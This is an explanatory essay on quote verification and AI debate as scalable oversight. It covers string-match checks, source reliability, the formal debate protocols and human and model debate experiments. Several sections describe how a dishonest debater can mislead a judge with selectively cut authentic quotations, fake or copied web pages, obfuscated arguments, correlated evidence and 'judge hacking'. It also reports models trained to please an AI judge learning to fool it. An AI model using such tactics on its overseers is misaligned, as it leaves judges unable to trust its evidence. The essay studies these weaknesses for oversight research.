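# Quote authenticity and source reliability in AI fact-checking on the open web

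## What a quotation check establishes

In AI fact-checking, language models gather evidence about a claim and decide whether it holds. Models sometimes make up facts, and even sources, so developers often have a model quote a passage from a named document in its answer. A second, much simpler program then looks for that passage in the document. One proposal for supervising AI systems that have more information than their supervisors also uses such checks. Two models argue over a claim before a weaker judge, and each supports its side with quotations.

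Suppose someone registers a web address and puts up a page under the name of a university hospital that has nothing to do with it. The page contains the false statement "A single dose of vitamin C within an hour of a tick bite prevents Lyme disease." The next day, a user asks a model whether vitamin C prevents Lyme disease. The model finds the page in a web search, answers yes and quotes the sentence. The checking program finds the same sentence on the page and labels the quotation "verified". The user now has a wrong medical answer with a verified quotation under it, even though no part of the system malfunctioned.

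### Five questions

The user wanted to know whether vitamin C works. Getting from a quotation to an answer means settling five questions, and the program addressed only the first.

1. Do the quoted words appear, as quoted, in the document? (Quote authenticity.)
2. Does the document come from whom it claims to come from?
3. Would the words, if true, justify the claim? (Support.)
4. How far is this source's saying something a reason to believe it? (Source reliability.)
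5. Is the claim true?

In the case described, the quoted words are on the page, but the hospital did not write them. A checking program does not check where the document came from. Finding out who wrote it requires other evidence, such as who registered the web address or whether the hospital's own site links to the page.

Even when a document is genuine, a quotation from it may not fully support the claim, and researchers have measured how often this happens. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen language models 222 medical questions and sections from four guidelines issued by the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines. A separate language model, which saw only the question, the claim and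 its quotations, then judged how much of the claim the quotations supported.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model in the test, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Few quotations were completely irrelevant. In 347 of the 401 cases where Claude Opus 5's quotations fell short, the claim contained a detail that they lacked. One answer advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient from the twelfth week, but the quotation gave the dose and purpose without saying when to start. In other cases, the model made a recommendation stronger than the guideline's or extended it to patients the quoted passage did not cover.

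The 37.1% is the lowest of three runs (the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%), and the verdicts come from a model. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model agreed closely with them, scoring 0.86 and 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The missing evidence was often in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Much of the gap therefore comes from quoting too little, but a reader who sees only the quotation cannot tell a detail that Claude left unquoted from one that has no basis.

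The sentence about tick bites has no such defect, because it would settle the user's question if it were true. Suppose a private clinic that sells vitamin infusions wrote it and signed it openly. The words are authentic, the clinic is who it claims to be, and the sentence fully supports the answer, but the clinic's word on this subject is a poor reason to believe it. The same clinic may be reliable about its own opening hours. Reliability comes in degrees and varies with the subject, which is one reason string comparison cannot establish it.

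Reliable sources also contain mistakes, and correct statements go out of date. Zhang and colleagues, whose own material combines a guideline from 2019 with others from 2025 and 2026, concede that a claim fully supported by a guideline may still be clinically wrong if the guideline is outdated. They add that a claim may be correct even if its quotation does not fully support it. An unreliable website can also contain a true sentence. A "no" to one of the first four questions therefore removes a reason to believe the claim but does not by itself show that the claim is false.

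### The string match, step by step

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, describe a simple check that tests whether a quoted passage occurs in the source text. They built it for experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. The debaters could read a short science-fiction story. The judge, a person or another model, could not, and had to choose between two answers to a question about the story after reading three rounds of argument. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong while the judge asks it questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same two procedures and also provided a quotation check for tasks with a source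 article.

The check of Khan and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The debater encloses the quotation in a pair of markers.
2. The program strips the punctuation from the quotation and from the story and puts both in lower case.
3. The program looks for the quotation, as one unbroken string, anywhere in the story.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the quotation verified. If not, it labels the quotation unverified.

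If a debater uses ordinary quotation marks without the markers, the program does not check the quotation, and the judge is instructed to treat those words as unverified too. A quotation *q* is verified against a document *d* exactly when N(*q*) is a substring of N(*d*), where N is the clean-up in step 2. This rule does not depend on the disputed claim, the author or the date.

Suppose that a genuine hospital page reads: "No trial has shown that vitamin C prevents Lyme disease, and 2.5 grams a day is too much." After the clean-up the program holds this string: *no trial has shown that vitamin c prevents lyme disease and 25 grams a day is too much*. Four quotations from the page would fare like this:

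| Quotation | Label | Faithful to the page? |
|---|---|---|
| "NO TRIAL has shown that vitamin C prevents Lyme disease" | Verified | Yes |
| "No trial shows that vitamin C prevents Lyme disease" | Unverified | Yes, as a paraphrase |
| "Vitamin C prevents Lyme disease" | Verified | No, it reverses the meaning |
| "25 grams a day is too much" | Verified | No, the dose is ten times too high |

The paraphrase fails the check because it turns two words into one. This is the right result for a test of quotation, since the words do not appear as quoted, but a judge who reads "unverified" as "untrue" will draw the wrong conclusion. A debater who mistypes one word also gets the same label as one who invents a passage. To count invented quotations, Khan and colleagues needed a separate rule of thumb, which was to look for quotations of more than seven words that shared no short runs of words with the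 story.

The false dose passes when the program's clean-up deletes the decimal point without leaving a space in its place. A bare string match also ignores word boundaries, so "effective in adults" passes against a page that reads "ineffective in adults". Both are errors in the authenticity test itself, and programmers can fix them with better rules.

No such repair exists for "Vitamin C prevents Lyme disease", because those words appear on the page in that order. The quotation is authentic, and the fault lies in what the debater cut. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, consultants arguing for a wrong answer often did something similar on a larger scale, choosing passages that seemed to fit their answer and avoiding those that would have refuted it. Every passage chosen this way can still receive the label.

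More text from the same page can expose this kind of cut. A counter-quote is a quotation that one debater uses to rebut or correct the other's. Here the opponent would quote the whole clause, beginning with "No trial has shown", and the program would verify that too. From the second round on, Khan and colleagues told their debaters to pick passages that disproved the opponent's case. The scoring criteria in the debaters' instructions gave credit for showing that an opponent's quotation was misleading.

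Designers can also choose how closely a quotation must match its source. Zhang and colleagues accept exact matches and two looser kinds. The first looser kind ignores differences in capitals, quotation mark style, dash type and repeated spaces, and removes the guideline's own reference numbers and list bullets. It does not remove all punctuation, so decimal points remain. The choice matters for some models. Only 44.8% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, matched exactly, and another 23.9% matched once these typographic differences were ignored.

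The other looser kind of match allows an ellipsis if the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order. This follows ordinary scholarly practice, but it can pass a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "The panel recommends the drug for severe cases and advises against it for healthy adults." The quotation "The panel recommends the drug ... for healthy adults" would pass. The rule made little difference for most models in the study, but 7.3% of all quotations from GPT-4.1 mini passed only because of it.

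A label also has no effect unless the judge acts on it. Under Khan and colleagues' first instructions, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They discounted arguments whose quotations had failed the check only after the researchers explained the labels more explicitly. For human judges, the researchers coloured verified quotations green and unverified ones yellow. Green meant only that the quoted string appeared in the story, but a judge could easily read it as "correct".

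### What changes on the web

In these experiments, the story was a fixed trusted text, a single document that both debaters could read and that settled the right answer by definition. The program had the full text on file, and nobody changed it between the debate and the check. Open-web systems instead begin with retrieval, in which a system searches a collection or the web and passes the documents it finds to a model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built on Google Search that could be made to quote exactly but passed documents to the model regardless of their source. Even the narrow question of whether a quote is authentic is harder to answer on the open web, because "the document" may mean several different texts.

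A web page can change between the time the model reads it and the time a program checks the quotation. If the owner of the false hospital page deletes the quoted sentence in between, the check will label an accurate quotation unverified. The same happens when an honest newspaper corrects the sentence. The owner can also add a sentence to an old page without changing its date. If the whole page disappears, a carelessly designed program may record a failed match, as though the model had invented the quotation. The usual remedy is to save a copy, with the date and time, when the model first reads the page. A match then establishes that the words were in the saved copy. Anyone who relies on it later has to trust whoever made the copy and decide whether a sentence that its author has since withdrawn should still count.

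A search snippet is the short extract that a search engine displays under each result, and it often joins pieces from separate parts of a page. Some systems give the model only the snippets to save time and money. If the program checks a quotation against the snippet, a match shows only that the search engine displayed those words. The words just before them, which might be "It is a myth that", may never have reached the model, the checking program or the opposing debater. The quotation can therefore mislead even though nobody lied or misquoted. Nobody can quote the missing text in reply unless one of them opens the page.

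A third difficulty arises when a model rewrites the text before anyone quotes it. A system may use one model to summarise a long page, translate it, or expand a snippet into fuller prose, then give the result to a second model as the source. The second model can copy this text exactly and still attribute words to the author that the author never wrote. This can happen even with carefully prepared collections. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to transcribe the figures and tables in their guidelines into plain text, so a quotation from a table in that collection is a quotation from GPT-4o's transcription. If the transcription contained a wrong number, a quotation check would accept that number as verbatim and reject the one printed in the original.

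The system can make a label more informative with little extra work by recording whether the program searched the live page, a dated copy, a snippet or a model's rewritten version. If the original exists as text, the program can search that and use the rewritten version only to help the model navigate the source.

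## The argument for counter-quotes and its reliance on a trusted text

A genuine quotation can mislead even a reader who knows which text it came from. Menick and colleagues found that GopherCite could quote a page faithfully and still give a false answer, and in 2022 they suggested giving an opponent a reason to look for misleading quotations.

### How GopherCite quotes, and where it fails

GopherCite's language model writes several candidate answers to a question, each based on a single page from the top search results. Each candidate is a single string containing a claim, the page's title and a quotation. As the model writes the quotation, the software can restrict it to words copied from the page. Without the restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training. A second model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, scores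 the candidates, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions of the system met both criteria on 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their system "trusts" what the search returns.

Raters also judged GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to elicit false answers from models, and found 59.3% both supported and plausible. In a separate exercise, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to reference answers, and found only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Gopher, the underlying model, scored 21.2% on that measure without quoting anything. Gopher's answers were truthful more often than GopherCite's (31.0% against 22.4%) but informative less often, so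 some of that advantage may come from less committal answers.

The examples in the paper suggest that the gap between 59.3% and 22.2% arose because the model misread accurate web pages, not because the pages were bad. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that correctly reports the drink's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted an accurate plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The model treated the slogan and the novel's plot as statements of fact. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed this but still marked the answers as supported.

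Requiring GopherCite to quote something made these mistakes more likely, because hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because it could quote an article debunking the 10% myth.

### Two jobs for an opponent

Menick and colleagues suggest two uses for debate but tested neither. One is to expose cherry-picking. A quotation from a study may convince a reader who does not know that several other teams failed to repeat the result. An opponent who wants to defeat the claim has a reason to find those teams' studies and quote them.

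The other use is to help people decide which sources to trust. Menick and colleagues describe this as a hard task in itself, and they propose using debate or related methods in which AI assistants support a person's judgement.

These jobs place different demands on the judge. To recognise cherry-picking, the judge has to see that other studies disagree with the quoted one. A few counter-quotes may be enough to show this if everyone accepts that all the studies are honest. To assess a source, the judge has to decide whom to believe, and the opponent's evidence on that question also comes from sources.

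A simpler remedy would be an allowlist of approved sources that the system may quote. Menick and colleagues argue against relying on one because even a fairly good collection such as Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list would cover every claim that people want to check. The system would present errors from listed sites as coming from approved sources, and it would miss true statements on other sites, such as a village council's notice about a closed bridge.

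Both reasons are sound, but they only show that a list is not enough by itself. A judge could still treat a source's place on the list as one piece of evidence. Coverage also matters less in a narrow field. A hospital pharmacy that only answers questions about drug doses might need very few sources. How much a curated collection improves accuracy over web search would have to be measured.

### From one text to the web

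Counter-quotes work best when the debaters argue over a fixed trusted text. The evidence is finite and neither side can add to it, so a diligent opponent can read all of it. The text also defines the right answer, so nobody can object that a story is wrong about its own characters. In the debates described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), verified quotations from the passage under discussion "form ground-truth evidence in the debate", which is a fair description when the passage is right by definition.

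None of this holds on the web. No opponent can read every page that bears on a claim. Either debater's backers, or a stranger with something to sell, can publish new pages before the debate begins. And no page determines whether vitamin C prevents Lyme disease, since that depends on what happens in patients.

As a result, an opponent's failure to produce a counter-quote is weaker evidence for a claim. Menick and colleagues note that no short quotation can support "No US President was ever an AI researcher". They argue that debate could help, because the claim gains support when an opponent looking for a counterexample fails to produce one. This argument is reasonable for presidents, who are few and well documented, but much weaker for a claim such as "no patient has ever been harmed by this supplement", because a patient may have been harmed without leaving any record that a search would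 find.

Suppose, for illustration, that an opponent working from a fixed text finds a contrary quotation for 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If the opponent finds nothing, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 19 (95% divided by 5%), and a counter-quote lowers them by the same factor. Now suppose that on the web the opponent still finds a contrary quotation for 95% of false claims, but also finds one for 90% of true claims. Finding nothing then only doubles the odds, and a counter-quote, which will appear in most debates, lowers them by about 5%. The judge therefore learns very little from the existence of a contrary quotation and has to look at who wrote it.

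An opponent's silence can mislead even when they can see the whole argument. *Debate update*, a report on trials of debate with human judges and debaters, describes how a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that is very hard to locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. On the web, the argument might be a health report with 300 references, one of which does not exist. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still run out of time before reaching that reference.

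### Where arguments about sources end

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a common reason for expecting debate to work without a fixed text. The speaker argues that debaters trained to win do not simply make things up, because they are asked to back factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers. This helps if the judge can tell good evidence from bad. Otherwise, the debaters end up disputing the source instead of the claim.

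In the tick-bite example, one debater quotes the false hospital page, and the opponent replies with a notice on the real hospital's website that the page is fake. The first debater then quotes a blog post alleging that a hacker posted the notice, and the opponent needs another source to answer the blog. Each reply relies on a page that the other side can attack, so in principle the exchange can go on forever.

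Real debates stop after a few rounds, even if the dispute isn't settled. If the judge runs out of time, the last accusation goes unanswered, and a debater who knows this can save a false one for the end.

A judge can better settle the debate with evidence that neither debater could have produced, such as the web address's registration record or the links on the hospital's own site, which a forger cannot easily alter. The judge can look these up directly instead of taking either debater's word for them, so questions about who wrote a page will often be settled.

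The vitamin clinic's openly signed page is a harder case. Everyone agrees on who wrote it, but they dispute whether the clinic tends to be right. Evidence on that comes from clinical trials, regulators and medical societies, which are also sources. The debate usually ends when one side cites a source that the judge already trusts, such as a national health agency. People end their own inquiries the same way, often sensibly. But the outcome of the debate then depends on whether that trust is well placed, and an opponent can correct misplaced trust only by citing a source that the judge trusts more.

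### A small model of conflicting sources

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how much depends on telling sources apart. Suppose a source is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable source always answers a yes-or-no question correctly. An unreliable source asserts the claim half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann used a model of this kind in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), where an unreliable witness answers as if at random.

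If the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, with probability (1 − *r*)/2. The assertion therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

(*r* + (1 − *r*)/2) / ((1 − *r*)/2) = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A source with *r* = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 19, and one with *r* = 0.2 multiplies them by 1.5. Suppose a real hospital (*r* = 0.9) denies that vitamin C prevents Lyme disease, and the clinic (*r* = 0.2) asserts that it does. The judge starts at even odds.

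| What the judge has | Odds for the hospital's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital alone | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| The hospital against the clinic | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| The same pair, but the judge cannot tell which source is better | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The hospital against ten copies of the clinic's page, counted as one source | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| The same ten copies, counted as ten independent sources | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |

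In every row with two sides, each side can present a verified quotation that fully supports its answer, yet the probability ranges from 93% to 25% depending on what the judge knows about the sources. If the judge cannot tell the sources apart, the counter-quote cancels the original quotation and the probability returns to what it was before the debate.

An attack on a good source can also partly succeed. If the opponent quotes a page whose accusation makes the judge lower the hospital's *r* from 0.9 to 0.5, the hospital's multiplier falls from 19 to 3. The clinic's multiplier is 1.5, so the hospital's answer ends up with a probability of 67%, even if the accusation was false.

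The regress is somewhat less worrying in the model, because disagreement between sources is evidence about their reliability. After the hospital contradicts the clinic, the probability that the clinic is reliable drops from 20% to about 2%, while the hospital's drops only from 90% to 88%. A judge who starts with roughly correct opinions of the sources can therefore improve those opinions without another source. But they get worse if the judge treats copies as independent sources. With ten copies, the probability that the hospital is reliable falls to about 23%, so the judge distrusts the only good source in the debate. Eight copies are enough to push the probability that the hospital's answer is correct below 50%.

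Copies do this damage because the calculation multiplies the odds once for each source, which is correct only if the sources err independently. If ten sites reprint one press release, the nine later ones would have printed the same words whether or not they were true. Condorcet's jury theorem also requires independence. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit, 2003) explains that if each member of a group has a better than even chance of judging correctly, and the members judge independently, a majority becomes ever more likely to be right as the group grows.

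The clinic sells infusions and would probably recommend vitamin C whatever the evidence, so assuming that an unreliable source answers at random gives its assertion too much weight. If an unreliable clinic always asserts the claim, its assertion multiplies the odds by only 1.25 when *r* is 0.2. Ten copies miscounted as independent sources would then leave the hospital's answer at 67% instead of 25%. An opponent can therefore help even without a medical quotation by telling the judge what the clinic sells, provided that the judge believes the opponent and knows how to use the information.

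### What formal results assume about the judge

Theorists have proved that certain forms of debate lead to correct answers, and their proofs show where a judge is needed. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example close to web fact-checking. One AI system, Alice, defends a claim that should count as true if a majority of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. She asserts that two thirds of them do. Her opponent, Bob, can test this by checking a random sample of the papers she named. If the claim is false, at most half of all the papers qualify, so Alice must have misdescribed at least one sixth of them. Each random pick from her two thirds therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of exposing her. Ten independent picks would expose her at least 94% of the time.

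If Alice instead claims that 50 papers out of 99 qualify, a single bad one overturns her case, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol of Li and colleagues lets Bob object that such an argument is too fragile, and Alice loses if he is right. They measure fragility by ρ, the inverse of Bob's chance, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. When debaters divide each claim into *q* smaller ones over *d* levels, the number of repetitions Bob needs grows roughly with ρ to the power *d*, whereas checking everything takes *q* to the power *d*. With ρ at 4, 99 papers and two levels, these figures are 16 and 9,801. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can consult but not look inside.

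The saving is large, but it doesn't solve the problem of source reliability. Each of Alice's smaller claims is that a particular paper is correct and supports her, and a person must eventually judge whether that is true. If the person accepts a fabricated paper, Bob gains nothing by challenging it. The rule against fragile arguments also gives a dishonest debater a reason to supply many papers instead of one, and near-copies are an easy way to do so.

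Assuming that evidence is independent is also a problem in the theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed an earlier protocol for the same class of problems. An online post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that one of the paper's guarantees uses a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, and that the paper concedes the protocol cannot verify this independence. The post argues that a debater could offer correlated evidence that passes every check a judge could run and still removes the vote's safety margin. Its writer does not work on debate and says that no specialist has checked the argument, so it is best treated as a conjecture. The ten copied web pages are an informal example of the same weakness.

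The larger assumption is that the human verdicts define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate make this assumption. Under it, a judge who trusts the fake hospital is right by definition. A proof can then show that debate reaches the answer the judge's verdicts imply. That is useful when the verdicts are good, but the proof can't establish whether they are.

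Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead allow the person to make mistakes while checking a single model's claim. In their example, a conference organiser tests whether a schedule is free of conflicts by comparing randomly chosen requirements with fixed records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one is violated, each random check has at least a 1 in *J* chance of revealing a violation, whatever the model says. The organiser accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failure. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but they also make a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the model always answers adequately, ten checks guarantee only about a 60% chance of accepting a true claim.

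The method needs a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check, which the fixed records provide. Searching for a page that confirms the claim has no such limit if the party making the claim can publish pages. Checking more pages of that kind would increase confidence in the claim without giving more protection against false ones.

Another approach is to assume that the judge is usually right. Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, considers this in the post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that the human judge errs on at most a small share, ε, of questions, but nobody knows which ones. His protocol lets Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds whichever answers Bob overwrites within that limit.

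Irving also identifies a problem with this assumption. The judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted, and the questions that skilled debaters put to a judge may look nothing like the ones people normally meet. A low average error rate therefore gives little assurance when a debater chooses the cases. For example, a judge who is wrong about 1 website in 100 does very well in ordinary reading, but a dishonest debater can take every quotation from that one site, and the judge will be wrong each time.

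In the abstract for a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the same institute, makes a similar point about systematic errors, which debaters can exploit by steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He and two co-authors call this judge hacking. Random mistakes tend to even out over many verdicts, but debaters can exploit a habit such as trusting any page with a hospital's logo. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, and that even trained judges show anchoring and errors in statistical reasoning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Amanda Askell with the idea that debate helps only once judges reach a minimum level of ability. For the web, that minimum would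 have to include some skill at telling sources apart.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained to please an AI judge learns to fool it, and that adding a debate opponent reduces this. The finding supports including an opponent who can object, but it does not show that objections work when the judge is wrong about whom to trust.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Under the jury theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if the jurors err independently and are each right more than half the time. Three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each juror's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. Its best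 jury of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested juries as judges of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly. When all the judges on a panel were the same model and most had been given the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did not help. Carro and colleagues call these results preliminary. A dishonest debater would also try to find the judges' weak points, which the debaters in this study did not do.

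## Experiments in which debaters quote one fixed text

The reputation of debate with quotations comes from experiments that preceded Carro and colleagues' jury study, whose debaters had no document to quote. In the earlier experiments, two debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers chose the hard ones, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but careful readers with unlimited time got right. For each question, they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

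### From no effect to a ten-point gain

In the first experiments, published in two 2022 papers on one-turn and two-turn debates, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not significantly improve people's answers to QuALITY questions. The judges could see the whole passage, but only for 90 seconds.

A team at New York University then hid the story from the judge, except for the passages debaters quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports 413 sessions from 2023. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the words were verbatim. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could reveal at most 1.8% of a story per round. The judge could ask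 questions and gave a probability for each answer after every round. The judge also decided when to stop.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The team did not test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before seeing any argument, so they were close to guessing at that point.

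Consultants quoted an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges did worse. More authentic text did not help judges when one person with an assigned answer had chosen all of it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The team added consultancy only in June, after months of debates, and the group of participants changed over that time. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also less persuasive than human consultants when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges still reached the right answer 87% of the time with a GPT-4 consultant, compared with 60% with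 a human one.

The New York University team offers several reasons why its result differs from the 2022 results. Parrish's debaters faced at most one refutation, her judges could not question them, and judges may have learned more from 90 seconds of skimming than from the debaters' excerpts. Khan and colleagues later found identical accuracy whether or not human judges could ask questions, which counts against the second reason.

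### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, of which GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive, and checked quotations with the string match described earlier. Each debater had 150 words per round and each consultant had 300, so debate and consultancy transcripts had the same word limit. Thirty people trained as judges, and the researchers selected 21 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, not for accuracy. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgements across all conditions.

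| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help | With the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*) | 84% | 74% | Not tested, near 50% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (same study) | 78% | 80% | Not tested, near 50% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% | At least 89% (estimate) |
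| Models judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for model judges, because consultancy barely helped them. They were still much less accurate than a model that could read the story.

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Persuasive skill helped both sides of a debate, but helped the side with the right answer more. Khan and colleagues caution that developers had already trained these models towards honesty, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for a model inclined to deceive.

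Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result extended beyond science fiction. Besides QuALITY, they used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In this version, the debaters received an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Each task had 128 questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

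On these tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the article, except that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than alone. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves. So for a single web page of ordinary length, a judge would probably do better to read the page than to hear two models argue about it, though debate is more useful when there is too much to read.

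Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore looked separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks with an article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall with such a consultant than with a debate in which one debater had chosen its side the same way. But judges in the debate noticed much more often when the model had chosen wrongly. An opponent is thus most useful when the adviser is sometimes wrong, and somewhat reduces judges' accuracy when the adviser is right.

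### How a counter-quote corrects a selective quotation

An invented example illustrates the New York rules. In a story, a salvage captain named Orr turns his ship back towards a wreck. The judge must decide whether he does so to rescue survivors (the wrong answer) or to get the cargo (the right answer).

In the opening round, the dishonest debater quotes Orr's radio message, "I won't leave those men out there." The honest debater, writing at the same time, quotes a line about Orr's debts. The judge finds the radio message more convincing and puts the chance of a rescue at 75%.

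In the second round the honest debater quotes the next lines of the story: "He switched off the set. 'That'll keep the other crews away,' he told the mate. 'There's nobody alive over there.'" The judge now puts the chance of a rescue at 10%. Both quotations are authentic, and the first would support the rescue answer if Orr had meant it, but the second shows that he did not. The judge can accept this without deciding which debater is more honest, because both passages come from the same story, which makes clear what Orr wanted.

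The judges in New York had a reason to wait for such a reply. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped after the opening round in this example would score log₂(0.25) = −2. One who continued once would score log₂(0.9) − 0.05, or about −0.2. The scores ranked judges on a leaderboard but did not affect their pay.

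Even so, judges often stopped too soon. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates between people came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's quotations. Another 8% came immediately after the judge switched sides, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. Requiring one more round in both situations would be an easy remedy.

### Errors that remain when every quotation is genuine

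The New York University team read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and assigned one or more causes to each. There were only about two dozen such debates, so the percentages are rough.

The most common cause of error, at 46%, was the honest debater failing to present important evidence when it was needed. The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the errors. The dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition in 29%, and the judge misread the question in 17%. Bad questions, such as ones whose official answer was plainly wrong, caused 13%.

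Khan and colleagues also found that mistaken verdicts in debates came mostly from weak arguments for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, the main problem was that the judge never got a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the crucial passage. The same problem accounted for 52% of the errors in the New York consultancies.

Checking quotations doesn't verify what a debater says between them. A debater can quote Orr accurately and then misdescribe the scene around him. Honest debaters also made false statements sometimes, usually because they had misread the story, and judges who noticed tended to vote against them. In at least one New York debate, the honest debater lied, thinking it would help.

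Most of these errors could be corrected with text from the story. If an honest debater overlooks the decisive passage, a better debater can find and quote it, and the judge can trust the quote.

### Choosing evidence and answering it

These experiments do not clearly show that the benefit of debate comes from replying to quotations. A debate gives the judge two selections of evidence in the first round, before anyone has replied. If replies mattered a great deal, longer debates should produce better verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. They note that additional rounds did not help on QuALITY in Khan and colleagues' tests either.

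They also point to another of those tests, in which quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with arguments. They take this to suggest that most of the gain came from the verified quotations rather than the arguing. On this reading, the honest debater helps the judge most by quoting the right passage, and criticising the opponent adds little.

The early stops in New York suggest that replies sometimes matter, at least between skilled people. But the team did not compare those verdicts with what the same judges would have decided after another round. Stronger evidence shows that letting each side choose quotes helps when one side alone could present the text misleadingly. A counter-quote could plausibly also help as a rebuttal, but this is less well established.

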